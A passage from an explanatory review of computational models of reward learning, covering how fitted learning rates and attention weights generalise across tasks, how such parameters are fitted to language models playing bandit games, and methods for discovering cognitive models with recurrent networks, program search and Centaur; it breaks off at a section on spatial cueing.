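If the coins have moved to the other box, the fast learner is right to give up on this one, whereas the slow learner needs seven losses before its value falls by half. But if the box still pays 80% of the time and the person was unlucky, the fast learner has discarded a lot of good information. Even if the box never changes, each learner's value keeps fluctuating around 0.8 in the long run, with a standard deviation of √[0.8 × 0.2 × α/(2 − α)], which is about 0.26 for the fast learner and 0.09 for the slow one.

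So neither learning rate is better in general, and a person who learns fast in one task and slowly in another may be adapting sensibly. Even if a person's learning rate changes between tasks, people with higher rates than others in one task might still tend to have higher rates than others in the next. Similarly, runners who are fast over 100 metres tend to be fast over 200, though their times differ.

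### Attention as a parameter

Attention can enter these models too, because most objects have several features and a learner can't tell at first which one led to the reward. Niv and colleagues studied this in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (2015). People chose among three objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these dimensions affected reward in each game. Choosing the object with the right feature, such as red, was rewarded 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others 25%. The model that best predicted people's choices stored a value for every feature, added these up to value an object, and reduced the values of features that the chosen object lacked. Over time, only the features that the person kept choosing had high values, so most of what was on the screen had little effect on the model's predictions.

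In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (2017), Leong, Radulescu and colleagues gave attention its own weights. The value of an object is

V = φ₁v₁ + φ₂v₂ + φ₃v₃

where v₁ is the value of its feature on the first dimension, φ₁ is the attention weight of that dimension, and the three weights add up to one. The weights can affect learning as well:

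v₁ ← v₁ + αφ₁(r − V)

and likewise for the other dimensions. Suppose someone gives colour a weight of 0.8 and shape and texture 0.1 each, all values start at 0, and α is 0.5. A reward for choosing a red, square, dotted object raises the value of red by 0.4, but raises the values of square and dotted by only 0.05 each.

These weights are close to what psychologists mean by attention. They prioritise some information and change how strongly each feature counts, and because their total is fixed, more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. However, φ₁ always multiplies another parameter, α during learning and β during choice. Someone who attends strongly to colour will therefore update the value of red in exactly the same way as someone who attends to all features equally but has a higher learning rate for colours. Choices may help distinguish these two explanations, but only if the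 model's other assumptions are right.

Leong and colleagues addressed this by measuring the weights separately. Each of their objects combined a face, a landmark and a tool. They recorded where participants looked and used patterns of brain activity to estimate which of the three each participant was processing. They then put the measured weights into the model during choice, during learning, during both or during neither. The version with weights during both predicted choices best. This is much better evidence for attention than a fitted weight would be, because the measured weights didn't come from the choices they were supposed to explain.

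### Three tasks, 291 people

Eckstein and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, asked whether parameters mean the same thing in different tasks. Studies of child development gave them reason to doubt that they do. Some had found that learning rates rise with age, while others had found that they fall, peak in adolescence, reach their lowest point in adolescence, or hardly change. Some of these studies may have been wrong, or each may have been right about its own task.

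In a single session, 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks. For each task, Eckstein and colleagues used the cognitive model that had performed best in a comparison with several others.

| | Butterfly task | Coin task | Key task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learn | Which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers | Which of two boxes holds the coins | Which of three keys goes with each picture |
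| Chance of reward if correct | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Chance of reward if wrong | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Does the correct answer change? | No | Yes, two to nine times | No |
| Length | 120 trials | 120 trials | About 430 trials in ten blocks |
| Parameters of the best model | Learning rate after reward, forgetting, decision noise | Learning rates after reward and after no reward, decision noise, tendency to repeat choices | Both learning rates, forgetting, decision noise, capacity of working memory and reliance on it |

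The butterfly model does not learn from a missing reward, so it has no learning rate for that case. The coin model also updates the box the person did not choose, as though it had produced the opposite outcome. The key model combines gradual learning with a working memory that stores a few pictures and their keys. The key task measures the capacity of this memory by varying the number of pictures in a block from two to five.

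Eckstein and colleagues distinguished two assumptions behind the usual practice. The first is that parameters are generalisable, meaning that a person gets the same value whatever the task or model. The second is that they are interpretable, meaning that each isolates one mental process. A parameter could have one property without the other. For instance, a parameter that mostly reflected people's effort might be similar in every task without measuring anything specific about learning.

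The researchers tested generalisability by asking whether a parameter changed with age in the same way in each task, and whether its value in one task predicted its value in another. The learning rate after reward generalised fairly well. It rose with age and then levelled off in all three tasks. The linear and quadratic coefficients for age were 0.33 and −0.007 in the butterfly task, 0.28 and −0.006 in the key task, and 0.052 and −0.001 in the coin task (all p < 0.001). If age entered the regression in years, the first two curves level off at about 23 or 24. The learning rate in the butterfly task predicted the rates in the other two tasks, and each of those predicted it, but the rates in the coin and key tasks did not predict each other. Decision noise also changed with age in a similar way in each task, and it showed the same pattern of prediction.

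Even a completely stable parameter would not correlate perfectly between tasks, because people's choices are noisy and fitting adds error. Eckstein and colleagues therefore estimated how high the correlations could be and compared the human correlations with that ceiling. They simulated learners that had the same parameters in every task, fitted the models to the learners' choices, and repeated the whole analysis. In these simulations, correlations could exceed 0.5, each parameter's value in one task predicted its value in every other task, and no parameter's relationship with age differed between tasks.

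| Parameter | Change with age across tasks | Human correlations compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after reward | Similar | No reliable difference for butterflies and coins; lower for the other two pairs |
| Learning rate after no reward | Different | Lower |
| Forgetting | Similar | Lower |
| Decision noise | Similar | No reliable difference for butterflies and keys; lower for the other two pairs |

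On these tests, the learning rate after reward generalised about as well as decision noise, although the published summary is that decision noise generalised to some extent while learning rates and forgetting did not. The case against generalisation is strongest for the learning rate after no reward, because a missing reward means different things in the two tasks. In the key task it proves that the key was wrong, whereas in the coin task the correct box gives no reward on a quarter of trials, so it often makes sense to ignore a loss. People who responded to losses in the same way in both tasks would have made a mistake in at least one.

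Interpretability was poor for every parameter. Decision noise, which seemed to generalise best, overlapped heavily with others. In the butterfly task it correlated with several parameters from the other tasks, including reliance on working memory in the key task. Eckstein and colleagues found that, across all the measures, people differed most in a general tendency to do well and stay engaged. They compare this to "decision acuity", a similar factor that another group found in 32 measures from 830 young people. So some of what looks like a stable level of decision noise may be ordinary competence or effort.

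### What the reviewers objected to

*eLife* published the reviewers' comments with the paper. One reviewer, Angela Radulescu, had worked with Leong on the attention study. She suggested the simulated ceiling, which the first version of the paper lacked.

The reviewers' main worry was that the models left out processes people use. People probably use working memory in the butterfly task too, since there are only four butterflies to remember, but only the model of the key task includes it. When a model lacks a process, fitting it to the data shifts some other parameter to compensate, most likely decision noise. Parameters could then fail to match across tasks because the models were wrong, even if people's underlying traits were stable.

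Eckstein and colleagues agreed with most of this. They replied that adding working memory to the butterfly model would not work, because researchers can only estimate working memory capacity if the number of things to remember varies, and in that task it never does. They also said that their models, like nearly all models of this kind, omit attention, reasoning, planning and much else. They think the realistic response is to interpret a parameter only in combination with the task and model that produced it.

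The reviewers asked whether the result would change if every task had the same model. The reply was that no suitable model exists. A model simple enough for all three tasks would misdescribe each of them. A model containing every parameter would have too many to estimate, and some tasks would give no information about some of them. This is a fair reply, but it means the study can't show how much of the mismatch came from the people and how much from the differences between the models. Even "decision noise" is defined differently across the tasks, as a softmax parameter in the butterfly and coin tasks and as a rate of random responding in the key task.

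The ceiling does not remove this problem, though it does show that noise in the fitting was not the cause. The simulated learners worked exactly like the models and did not become tired or bored between tasks. Real people may tire or get bored, and may use processes that the models leave out, so they would probably have fallen short of the ceiling even with perfectly stable learning rates. No participant repeated a task, either. If a person's learning rate in the coin task would have been different an hour later, a low correlation with the butterfly task is little evidence about the effect of changing tasks. Eckstein and colleagues cited other research in which learning parameters were often reliable with good fitting methods, though learning rates were possibly less reliable than the rest.

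The reviewers also complained that the paper attacked something of a straw man, since researchers don't expect a learning rate to have the same absolute value in every task. Eckstein and colleagues revised the paper to give the successes more weight, but replied that review articles and meta-analyses routinely compare learning rates from different tasks as if they were the same thing. I don't think we need to choose between these positions, because the study's correlations test the weaker claim that people keep their standing relative to one another across tasks, and that claim was also poorly supported for several parameters.

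### Two models of the same choices

A companion paper, *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference provide complementary models for the unique advantage of adolescents in stochastic reversal* (2022), looks more closely at the coin task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues fitted both the learning model described above and a Bayesian model, which has no learning rate, to the choices of the same 291 people. The Bayesian model assumes that people know roughly how the game works and calculate the probability that the coins are in each box.

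Suppose someone believes that the correct box pays 75% of the time, that the wrong box never pays, and that the boxes swap on 5% of trials. She has just found a coin on the left. The coin proves that left was correct on that trial, so her belief that left is correct on the next one is 0.95. If left now pays nothing, Bayes' rule gives

(0.95 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.83

and after allowing for another possible swap, her belief is 0.79. The table compares this belief with the value of the left box in a learning model with α = 0.28, which also updates the other box.

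| Losses in a row on the left | Bayesian belief in left | Learned value of left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Both learners stay after one loss and start to prefer the other box after two. With some decision noise, it would take a lot of data to tell them apart.

If the correct box pays 90% of the time and the Bayesian learner knows it, a loss is stronger evidence than before, so two losses reduce her belief to 0.19. To match that, the learning model needs α = 0.56, twice the earlier rate. Only her knowledge of the game has changed, but a researcher who fitted only the learning model would conclude that she had become a faster learner. This is probably the clearest argument for interpreting learning rates within their tasks, because it applies even when the data are plentiful and the fitting is perfect.

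In the real data, people in their mid-teens did better at the coin task than younger or older participants. Under the learning model, this was because their learning rate after no reward was closest to optimal, while under the Bayesian model it was because they had more accurate beliefs about how the game worked. Eckstein, Master and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary and look for what they share. That seems reasonable for describing behaviour, but it leaves open whether teenagers update values or infer hidden states. To settle that, researchers would need a task in which the two models predict different choices, as revaluation tasks do for planning and stored predictions.

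### Learning rates of language models

Researchers have fitted the same equations to language models, which can play these games as text. *CogBench* (2024) tested more than 35 of them on seven psychology experiments and calculated ten measures of behaviour, including a learning rate. It set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, so the same prompt always led to the same answer. If a network's choices contain no randomness, a fitted decision noise parameter can only reflect how badly the cognitive model predicts them.

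Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) used three learning tasks in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* and found that language models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. This kind of asymmetry leads to optimism. For example, with a learning rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, the estimated value of an option that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise settles around 0.75 rather than 0.5. But the asymmetry reversed when the models learned about the option they had not chosen, and it disappeared when the task did not imply that they were making the choices. So at least for these models, the balance between the two learning rates depended on how the researchers framed the problem.

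The more recent *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) gives actual learning rates under two sets of rewards. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each network played 200 games of 100 trials in every condition, and the prompt listed all previous choices and outcomes. In one version both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, and in the other X yielded it 75% of the time and Y 25%. Wang and colleagues also varied sampling settings, including temperatures of 0, 1 and 2.

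The networks almost always chose X first and rarely switched. With equal rewards and the strictest sampling, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of losses. In at least 90% of games under those settings, one planet received 80% or more of the choices. People in an earlier experiment had split their choices almost evenly on average.

The typical fitted learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 when the planets gave equal rewards, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when they did not. The networks and the prompt wording were the same, so changing the rewards was enough to shift the parameter, but the estimates were highly consistent within each version of the game. A learning rate can therefore be very reliable in one task without generalizing to another, a distinction the reviewers of the human study wanted addressed.

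The estimates of decision noise are harder to trust. Wang and colleagues capped the inverse temperature at 5, and nearly every estimate was at that limit. They take this as a sign that the networks are deterministic. But if a network has stayed on a planet that is rewarded 25% of the time, the value of that planet will be around 0.25 and the value of the other will still be 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the model stays with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.25)), or 78%, so it should switch on about 22% of trials. To reproduce switching on only 3% of trials, the inverse temperature would have to be about 14.

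The model is therefore probably missing something, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome, which the winning model for the human coin task included. It also gives each planet an equal chance of being chosen on the first trial, but the networks nearly always chose X. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a repetition parameter might give different results. Until someone fits one, the low learning rates are also in doubt, because a tendency to repeat choices may look like slow learning in a model without that parameter.

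Decision noise did not carry over reliably either. At the highest sampling temperature, Gemini-2.5 had a fitted inverse temperature at the limit of 5 when the planets gave equal rewards, but only about 0.93 when they did not. In people, decision noise was among the parameters that generalised best, so the human pattern of stable and unstable parameters may not apply to networks.

*CogBench* and Wang and colleagues test how well networks learn from rewards that follow fixed probabilities. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used an inspection game, in which the best choice depends on what another player does. With normal prompting, a simple learning model won the comparison for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. But when the researchers let the fitted model play, its probability of choosing to work slowly rose, while the real networks still almost never chose to work. For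 Gemini, no learning model beat a reference player that mixed its choices in fixed proportions. A learning rate from the winning model would have looked normal, even though the networks showed little sign of the learning it was supposed to measure.

Changing how a network answers can also change its fitted parameters, even when the task stays the same. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time while the others showed red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. Instead of a learning rate, the fitted model had a related memory parameter. When it is zero, all evidence counts equally. Positive values make older evidence count less, and negative values make early evidence dominate.

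Guiomar and colleagues tested 36 combinations of language model and answering mode. When models could write out long reasoning before answering, their fitted parameters for weighing evidence and making the final choice moved towards the human range. After 15 presses, the button that GPT-5 named had an average probability of 52% of being the right one without extended reasoning, and 80% with it. It is not obvious which set of parameters belongs to GPT-5, because each set describes the model together with a way of using it.

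These studies vary rewards, framing and reasoning, but Wang and colleagues used only one wording of their prompt, so we cannot tell from their results whether a network would have the same learning rate if the planets had other names or appeared in the opposite order. A closer counterpart to the human study would give many networks several learning tasks, each in several wordings, and test whether the networks with high learning rates in one task also have them in the others. Two hundred games played by one network could not stand in for two hundred people, because at a temperature of zero the games differ only in which rewards happened to come up.

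Repeat testing is easier with networks than with people. A person who repeats a task remembers it and may be bored by it, but a network with fixed weights can start the same game again with no trace of the first attempt. Researchers could therefore measure how much a fitted learning rate varies across identical runs, and compare that with how much it varies when the task or the wording changes.

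## The view that the cognitive model should itself be learned from data

When reviewers complained that their models left out processes people probably use, Maria Eckstein and colleagues replied that nearly all models of this kind omit attention, reasoning and planning. Eckstein and other researchers have since tried using a flexible learning program to find the equations from people's choices, instead of writing them by hand and fitting a few parameters.

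A cognitive model can predict a subject's behaviour, by giving a high probability to what the subject does next, and explain it, by stating what the subject stores about the past and how each outcome changes it. A large neural network may predict very well but explain nothing, because its weights are about as hard to understand as the subject. It is still a useful benchmark. If it predicts new choices much better than the best hand-written model, the hand-written model has missed something regular in the behaviour, since pure noise can't be predicted.

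The usual models of reward learning seem to miss a lot. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) reports that models of a large human dataset succeeded only if they had several independent memory variables that could hold rich information about the past. This casts doubt on all models that adjust a single predicted reward after each outcome, including the two-equation model with a learning rate and decision noise.

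A flexible method could also find structure that isn't there. Researchers can test for this by fitting it to the choices of a simulated learner whose mechanism is known and checking whether it finds that mechanism. This is like parameter recovery, except that the method has to recover the equations as well as their parameters.

### Models with one to four units

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a few numbers, the activities of its units, from each step to the next. After every trial, it takes in the last choice and outcome, updates its units, and gives a probability for each option. Here the network serves as the cognitive model rather than the subject being tested, so "recurrent model" is a better name for it.

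Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted recurrent models to the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. Most of their models had between one and four units. A unit is comparable to a stored value in a hand-written model, but its update rule is much more flexible. A model with one or two units has 40–80 adjustable weights, compared with 2–10 parameters in the hand-written models. Ji-An and colleagues therefore scored all the models on choices not used for fitting.

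In every animal dataset, the recurrent models predicted choices better than any of more than 30 hand-written models. Two units were enough for the monkeys and rats. For mice in a harder task, four were enough, and larger models did no better. This suggests that an animal's choices in these tasks depend on only a few running summaries of its past.

With one unit, a researcher can see the whole strategy in a plot. Suppose the subject chooses between left and right, and let

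L = ln[P(left)/P(right)]

so that L is positive when the model favours left and zero when it is indifferent. For each kind of trial, such as a reward on the left, the researcher plots the change in L against L itself. A simple model-free learner might follow the rule

change in L = α(T − L)

where T is 3 after a reward on the left, −3 after a reward on the right, and 0 after no reward. Each kind of trial then produces a straight line. Its slope is −α, so the learning rate is visible in the plot, and it crosses zero at T, the preference that the learner would reach if the same thing kept happening. With α = 0.3, a reward on the left raises L by 1.5 if L was −2, but by only 0.3 if L was 2. Unexpected rewards have the largest effect.

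A Bayesian learner produces a different picture. If one option is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, as in the monkeys' task, and the learner ignores possible swaps, a reward on the left makes an undecided learner 70% confident that left is better. A learner who was 95% confident in right is still 89% confident after the same reward, so an unexpected reward changes a firm belief only a little. An unrewarded left choice is exactly as informative as a rewarded right choice, so the lines for those two events coincide.

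The plot for one monkey looked more like the model-free learner's. Unrewarded trials moved the monkey towards indifference, unexpected rewards caused large changes, and the lines that should coincide for a Bayesian learner did not. But the lines were curved, so the monkey had no single learning rate, and how fast it learned depended on how strong its preference already was. This is a more serious problem for fitted learning rates than the one Eckstein and colleagues raised, because the rate varied within a single task.

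In the two-unit model of a monkey, when an option went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other option. Hand-written models had left this out, and standard models of forgetting have values drift towards zero instead. Ji-An and colleagues added the drift to an ordinary learning model. The revised model beat the versions with conventional forgetting and predicted almost as well as the recurrent model, while still being a readable equation.

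To test whether the method could recover a known mechanism, Ji-An and colleagues simulated model-free, model-based and Bayesian learners. The recurrent models predicted the learners' choices as well as the true models did, and the best recurrent model had the same number of variables as the learner that produced the data. However, these learners came from families that psychologists already knew, and it is less clear how the method would handle a mechanism with many interacting parts.

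Learning the model from data also takes many trials. The recurrent models overtook hand-written ones only with 500–3,000 trials per subject, while people in the human datasets did 150–200. To reduce the number needed, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large model on everyone's choices, then trained a small model of each individual to match the large one's probabilities. For a representative mouse, this cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350. The best models of people had 5–20 units, which is too many to plot in this way, so the researchers used regression to summarise how each preference changed.

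### Plotting the strategy of a trained agent

Ji-An and colleagues then applied the plots to an artificial agent, which is the most direct transfer of this approach to machine learning. They trained a network on a two-stage task by meta-reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights over many games until the network can learn within a new game from its own choices and rewards. In a typical version of the task, choosing left usually leads to room 1 and occasionally to room 2, and choosing right does the reverse. One room gives rewards more often than the other, and the two reward rates occasionally swap without warning.

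Suppose the agent goes left, reaches room 2 by an unusual transition, and finds a reward. A model-free learner tends to go left again, while a model-based learner tends to switch to right, because right usually leads to room 2. Earlier researchers had seen the model-based pattern in agents of this kind, together with matching prediction errors, and concluded that the agents had learned model-based planning.

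But a Bayesian learner that works out which room is currently the good one would also switch, so switching alone doesn't distinguish it from a model-based learner. The plots do distinguish them, and the trained agent's plots looked like those of a Bayesian learner with a single variable. They differed from the plots of the model-based learners, even after the researchers fitted those models to the agent's behaviour, and from the plots for animals doing the same task.

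The match was close but imperfect. For a given starting preference and outcome, an exact Bayesian learner with one variable always changes its preference by the same amount. The agent's change also depended on earlier events, so its plot showed several parallel lines instead of one. Before training had converged, the agent resembled no known cognitive model. A comparison of only the standard models at that stage would still have identified a best fit, but describing the agent as that model would have been misleading.

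This method suits networks better than animals because a researcher can often read off a network's exact choice probabilities instead of estimating them from thousands of noisy choices. The same plots might help with the language models that Wang and colleagues tested on Planet X and Planet Y, for which the fitted decision noise was at its limit. If losses barely changed a model's preference, however strong it was, the plots would show this without anyone having to choose in advance between slow learning and a habit of repeating choices as the explanation. However, the plots describe how a network responds to its inputs, and several arrangements of its internal units could produce the same responses.

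### Separating the variables

The units of an ordinary recurrent model need not correspond to separate mental quantities. One unit might mix the value of the left option with a habit of repeating choices. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), discouraged such mixtures by making the model pay for information. Each variable z has its own small network, which looks at the available inputs and produces a weight w and a target u. The variable then changes by the rule

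z ← (1 − w)z + wu

The ordinary learning rule is a special case in which w is the learning rate and u is the reward. Here, w can depend on any of the small network's inputs, so the model can learn to use a learning rate that changes from trial to trial.

The payment comes from bottlenecks, which add random noise to each variable and to each input of the small networks. A bottleneck multiplies a value z by m and adds noise with standard deviation s, at a cost of

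½[(mz)² + s² − 1 − ln(s²)]

If m is 0 and s is 1, the output is pure noise and the penalty is zero. If m is 1 and s is 0.1, a value of 1 gets through almost intact, and the penalty is about 2.3. Training minimises the prediction error plus the total penalty multiplied by a weight. The model therefore keeps a bottleneck open only if the information improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

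Miller and colleagues first tried this on two simulated learners that did the same task in different ways. One stored a value for each option and updated only the value of the option it had chosen. The other kept a running average of all rewards and used it to determine whether the latest outcome was good enough to strengthen the choice just made. The recurrent model could use five variables but kept two in each case. For the first learner, each variable changed only after its option was chosen. For the second, one variable received only rewards, and the other received choices, rewards and the first variable. Both learned structures match the true mechanisms, including which variable influenced which.

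This is the clearest recovery test of any method in this group, because it compares the structure of the models as well as their predictions. But each simulated learner supplied 1,000 sessions of 500 trials, or half a million choices, while people in the butterfly task made 120. A network could supply half a million choices fairly easily, which is another reason the method may work better on networks than on people.

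Results from real rats were harder to interpret. With a low penalty, the models predicted the choices of 20 rats about as well as the best hand-written model, and with the lowest penalty they did slightly better. For one rat that Miller and colleagues describe in detail, the model had one variable at the highest penalty, two at a lower penalty, and three at a still lower one. The third variable changed slowly and altered how the other two were updated, whereas the slow component of the hand-written model only influenced choices directly. The number of variables a rat appears to track therefore depends on the chosen penalty. Miller and colleagues say that the recovered model need not be the mechanism in the brain, and they regard it as a hypothesis that new experiments should test.

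The method could also be tried on attention. In the model of Leong and colleagues, an attention weight multiplied the learning rate, so choices alone could hardly separate the two. A recurrent network trained on choices simulated from that model might learn only their product, as a single variable, because representing them separately would not improve its predictions. Bottlenecks favour the simplest description of the behaviour, but the true mechanism may be more complex.

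### Searching for programs

Psychologists have to interpret a recurrent model before they can use it. Program search removes this step by looking for a short computer program that predicts the subjects' choices. A language model edits programs, a scoring routine fits each new version to the data, and the better versions are edited further. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, applied this method to reward learning in three species and found programs that outperformed the best existing cognitive model for each.

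*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gives a better idea of how large the gains are. It uses five datasets and compares the typical probability that each model gave to the subject's actual choice. The best programs beat the hand-written models by 5.8 percentage points for people choosing among four options, 1.4 points for rats in a two-stage task, and only about half a point for rats, flies and monkeys in simpler tasks. Across the datasets, the programs did about as well as recurrent neural networks.

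Those programs were long and repetitive. By a standard measure of how much effort a programmer needs to understand code, they were almost 13 times as complex as the hand-written models. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs whose fit stayed above a set minimum. With the lowest minimum, the programs were simpler than the hand-written models, and nearly all the simplified programs still predicted better than the hand-written models did.

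One discovery came from a task in which people chose among four options, each paying between 1 and 100 points. In the program, the latest reward completely replaced the chosen option's old value, and the values of the other options drifted towards the recent average reward. Suppose someone gets 80 points from option A and then 50 from A. A standard learner still counts the 80 towards A's value. In the program, A is now worth 50 and the 80 only raises the values of the other options, which makes the person more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it. The latest reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards made them more likely to switch.

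That counts as explanation, since the program led to a specific prediction that the standard model contradicts. The evidence would be stronger if it came from a new experiment, because the search had selected the program for its fit to the same dataset. The variable names in such programs can also be misleading. Language models take them from concepts in the psychology literature, and a variable called "learning rate" may not work like one. When the researchers first read the code, it seemed to update the chosen value gradually, as textbook models do. They had to remove parts of the program to find that it overwrote the old value instead.

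A search that rewards fit can also select programs that score well by invalid means. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, added a check that rejects programs that behave randomly, use the choice they are supposed to predict, or use data from later trials. In a planning task, models found with the check scored about 221 on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, against 255 for the best hand-written model. Without this check or a second step that removes redundant parameters, one version of the search averaged 158, but almost 18% of the programs it accepted were random and 2.5% depended on the choice they were predicting. The scores also varied greatly between runs.

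In a task where the best of three options kept changing, the hand-written model explained differences between people with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The program that Kwon and colleagues found had a single learning rate and modelled people as forgetting the options they had not chosen. Schubert and colleagues also reported unequal learning rates in language models, so it would be worth checking whether forgetting could explain some of their result.

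Kwon and colleagues tested their method on human data, for which the true model is unknown, but one of their comparisons bears on whether the method could recover it. The search for a planning model reached an average final score of 221 when it started from an existing model, and a worse 241 when it started from a minimal one. With 200 candidate programs per run, the search from the minimal model evidently missed good models that it could have found from a better starting point.

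If the simulated subject in a recovery test for program search used a textbook algorithm, the language model might reproduce the algorithm from memory, and success would show little about the model's ability to learn from data. A harder test would use an invented rule, such as ignoring every third reward after a run of losses, with no hint of it in the task description.

### Centaur

All of these methods produce a separate model for each task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one model, Centaur, to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be written out as text. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They added new weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and trained these to predict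 each human response from the instructions and everything that had happened so far.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. It predicted their responses better than the specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. The average negative log-likelihood per response was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% for the response the person actually gave.

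Centaur also coped with changes to the tasks it was trained on. Its training data included the two-stage task as a story about spaceships, and it still did better than a standard cognitive model when the story was about magic carpets. It did much better than the cognitive model in a task with three options, after training on tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model scored 0.98 on that task, equivalent to a probability of 38%, when guessing would give 33%. The comparison mainly shows that a model fitted to one task can transfer very badly to the next, as the work on fitted parameters would suggest.

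The main dispute is about the behaviour Centaur produces by itself. In the tests above, it saw the person's real earlier choices before each prediction. This can hide a bad model, as the earlier example of a model that only repeats the last choice showed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* concludes that Centaur predicts well but generates behaviour that differs systematically from people's, so it is not yet a reliable stand-in for human participants.

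Binz and colleagues had anticipated the problem and let Centaur play three games using its own earlier responses. In one, which measures how people explore, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8. A statistical test found the averages equivalent to within 3 points, but that margin is wide. People's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9, so someone 3 points above average would beat roughly 85% of them. The second game, the two-stage task, gives better support. Some of Centaur's simulated runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as people's do, so it had not simply learned to act like an average person. In the third, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but artificial players only 35% of the time, and people show a similar difference.

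These results concern prediction and imitation. Centaur explains little about the mind by itself, because nobody fully understands the language model either. It may also face a different problem from a person, since someone who has seen 50 outcomes has to remember them, while Centaur has the whole record in its input.

For the same reason, it is hard to say what recovery would mean for Centaur. Researchers could train a copy on choices from a simulated planner, and it would probably learn to predict them. But Centaur has no labelled variable to compare with the planner's map, so success would show only that it can imitate a planner. It can still help explain behaviour indirectly, because if it predicts choices that a hand-written model gets wrong, those choices are evidently predictable and a researcher can look for the reason.

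### Using a language model's internals to propose models

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons inside a language model. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. They grouped the features of Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, into 270 "parcels" that respond to similar text, and had another language model describe what each parcel seemed to do.

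The discovery procedure used the two-stage task. Sun and colleagues selected people whose choices the language model predicted better than a classical model did, where the classical model combines planning with model-free learning. They recorded which parcels were associated with this advantage and gave the parcels' descriptions to GPT-5.2, which proposed missing mechanisms and turned them into code. In the resulting model, the weight on planning is no longer fixed and can fall when a person is unsure where each choice leads or when outcomes become surprising. The model also includes fatigue and a tendency to follow simple rules.

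As a control, Sun and colleagues ran the same procedure with the behavioural data but without any information about parcels. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. The Bayesian criterion adds a larger penalty, about 5.5 per parameter in the first dataset below and 6.0 in the second. The Bayesian scores below are calculated from their published figures, counting each trial as one observation.

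| | Classical model | Found from behaviour alone | Found with parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5 | 18 | 24 |
| Akaike score, first dataset | 268.8 | 268.7 | 262.5 |
| Akaike score, second dataset | 478.3 | 473.5 | 466.0 |
| Bayesian score, first dataset | 286 | 332 | 347 |
| Bayesian score, second dataset | 498 | 545 | 562 |

Lower scores are better, so the model found with parcels ranks first under one criterion and last under the other. The Bayesian criterion can penalise complex models too heavily, and neither score establishes which model is best. A better test would be to predict choices not used in the fitting, as Ji-An and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues excluded the test participants from the discovery stage, but they fitted all 24 parameters to each participant's complete record and scored the model on that same record.

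It is also uncertain how much the parcels helped. The model found with them beat the one found without them by 6 to 8 points on the Akaike criterion, but each model came from a search whose result depends partly on chance. When Kwon and colleagues repeated their own search five times on a similar task, the final scores differed by 5 to 20 points, depending on the starting model. Repeating both of Sun and colleagues' searches many times would show whether the parcels make a consistent difference.

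A recovery test would be especially useful because the parcels describe Gemma2-2B, not the people whose choices it was predicting. Researchers could simulate choices from the classical model plus one extra mechanism, such as fatigue, and run the whole procedure on them. If the procedure produced fatigue and little else, the parcels would look like a good source of hypotheses. If it again produced uncertainty, fatigue and rule-following, those ideas probably came from the language models rather than the data.

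## The view that internal measurements must settle what behaviour suggests

Cognitive models fitted to behaviour cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same responses, whether psychologists write the models by hand or learn them from data. Some researchers therefore treat a behavioural signature as a reason to look inside the system, and don't accept a claim about its mechanism until someone has measured its internal states.

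Spatial cueing offers good support for this view. The cueing effect is one of the best-known signatures of attention, but a short calculation with no capacity limit also produces it.

### A cueing effect from probabilities alone

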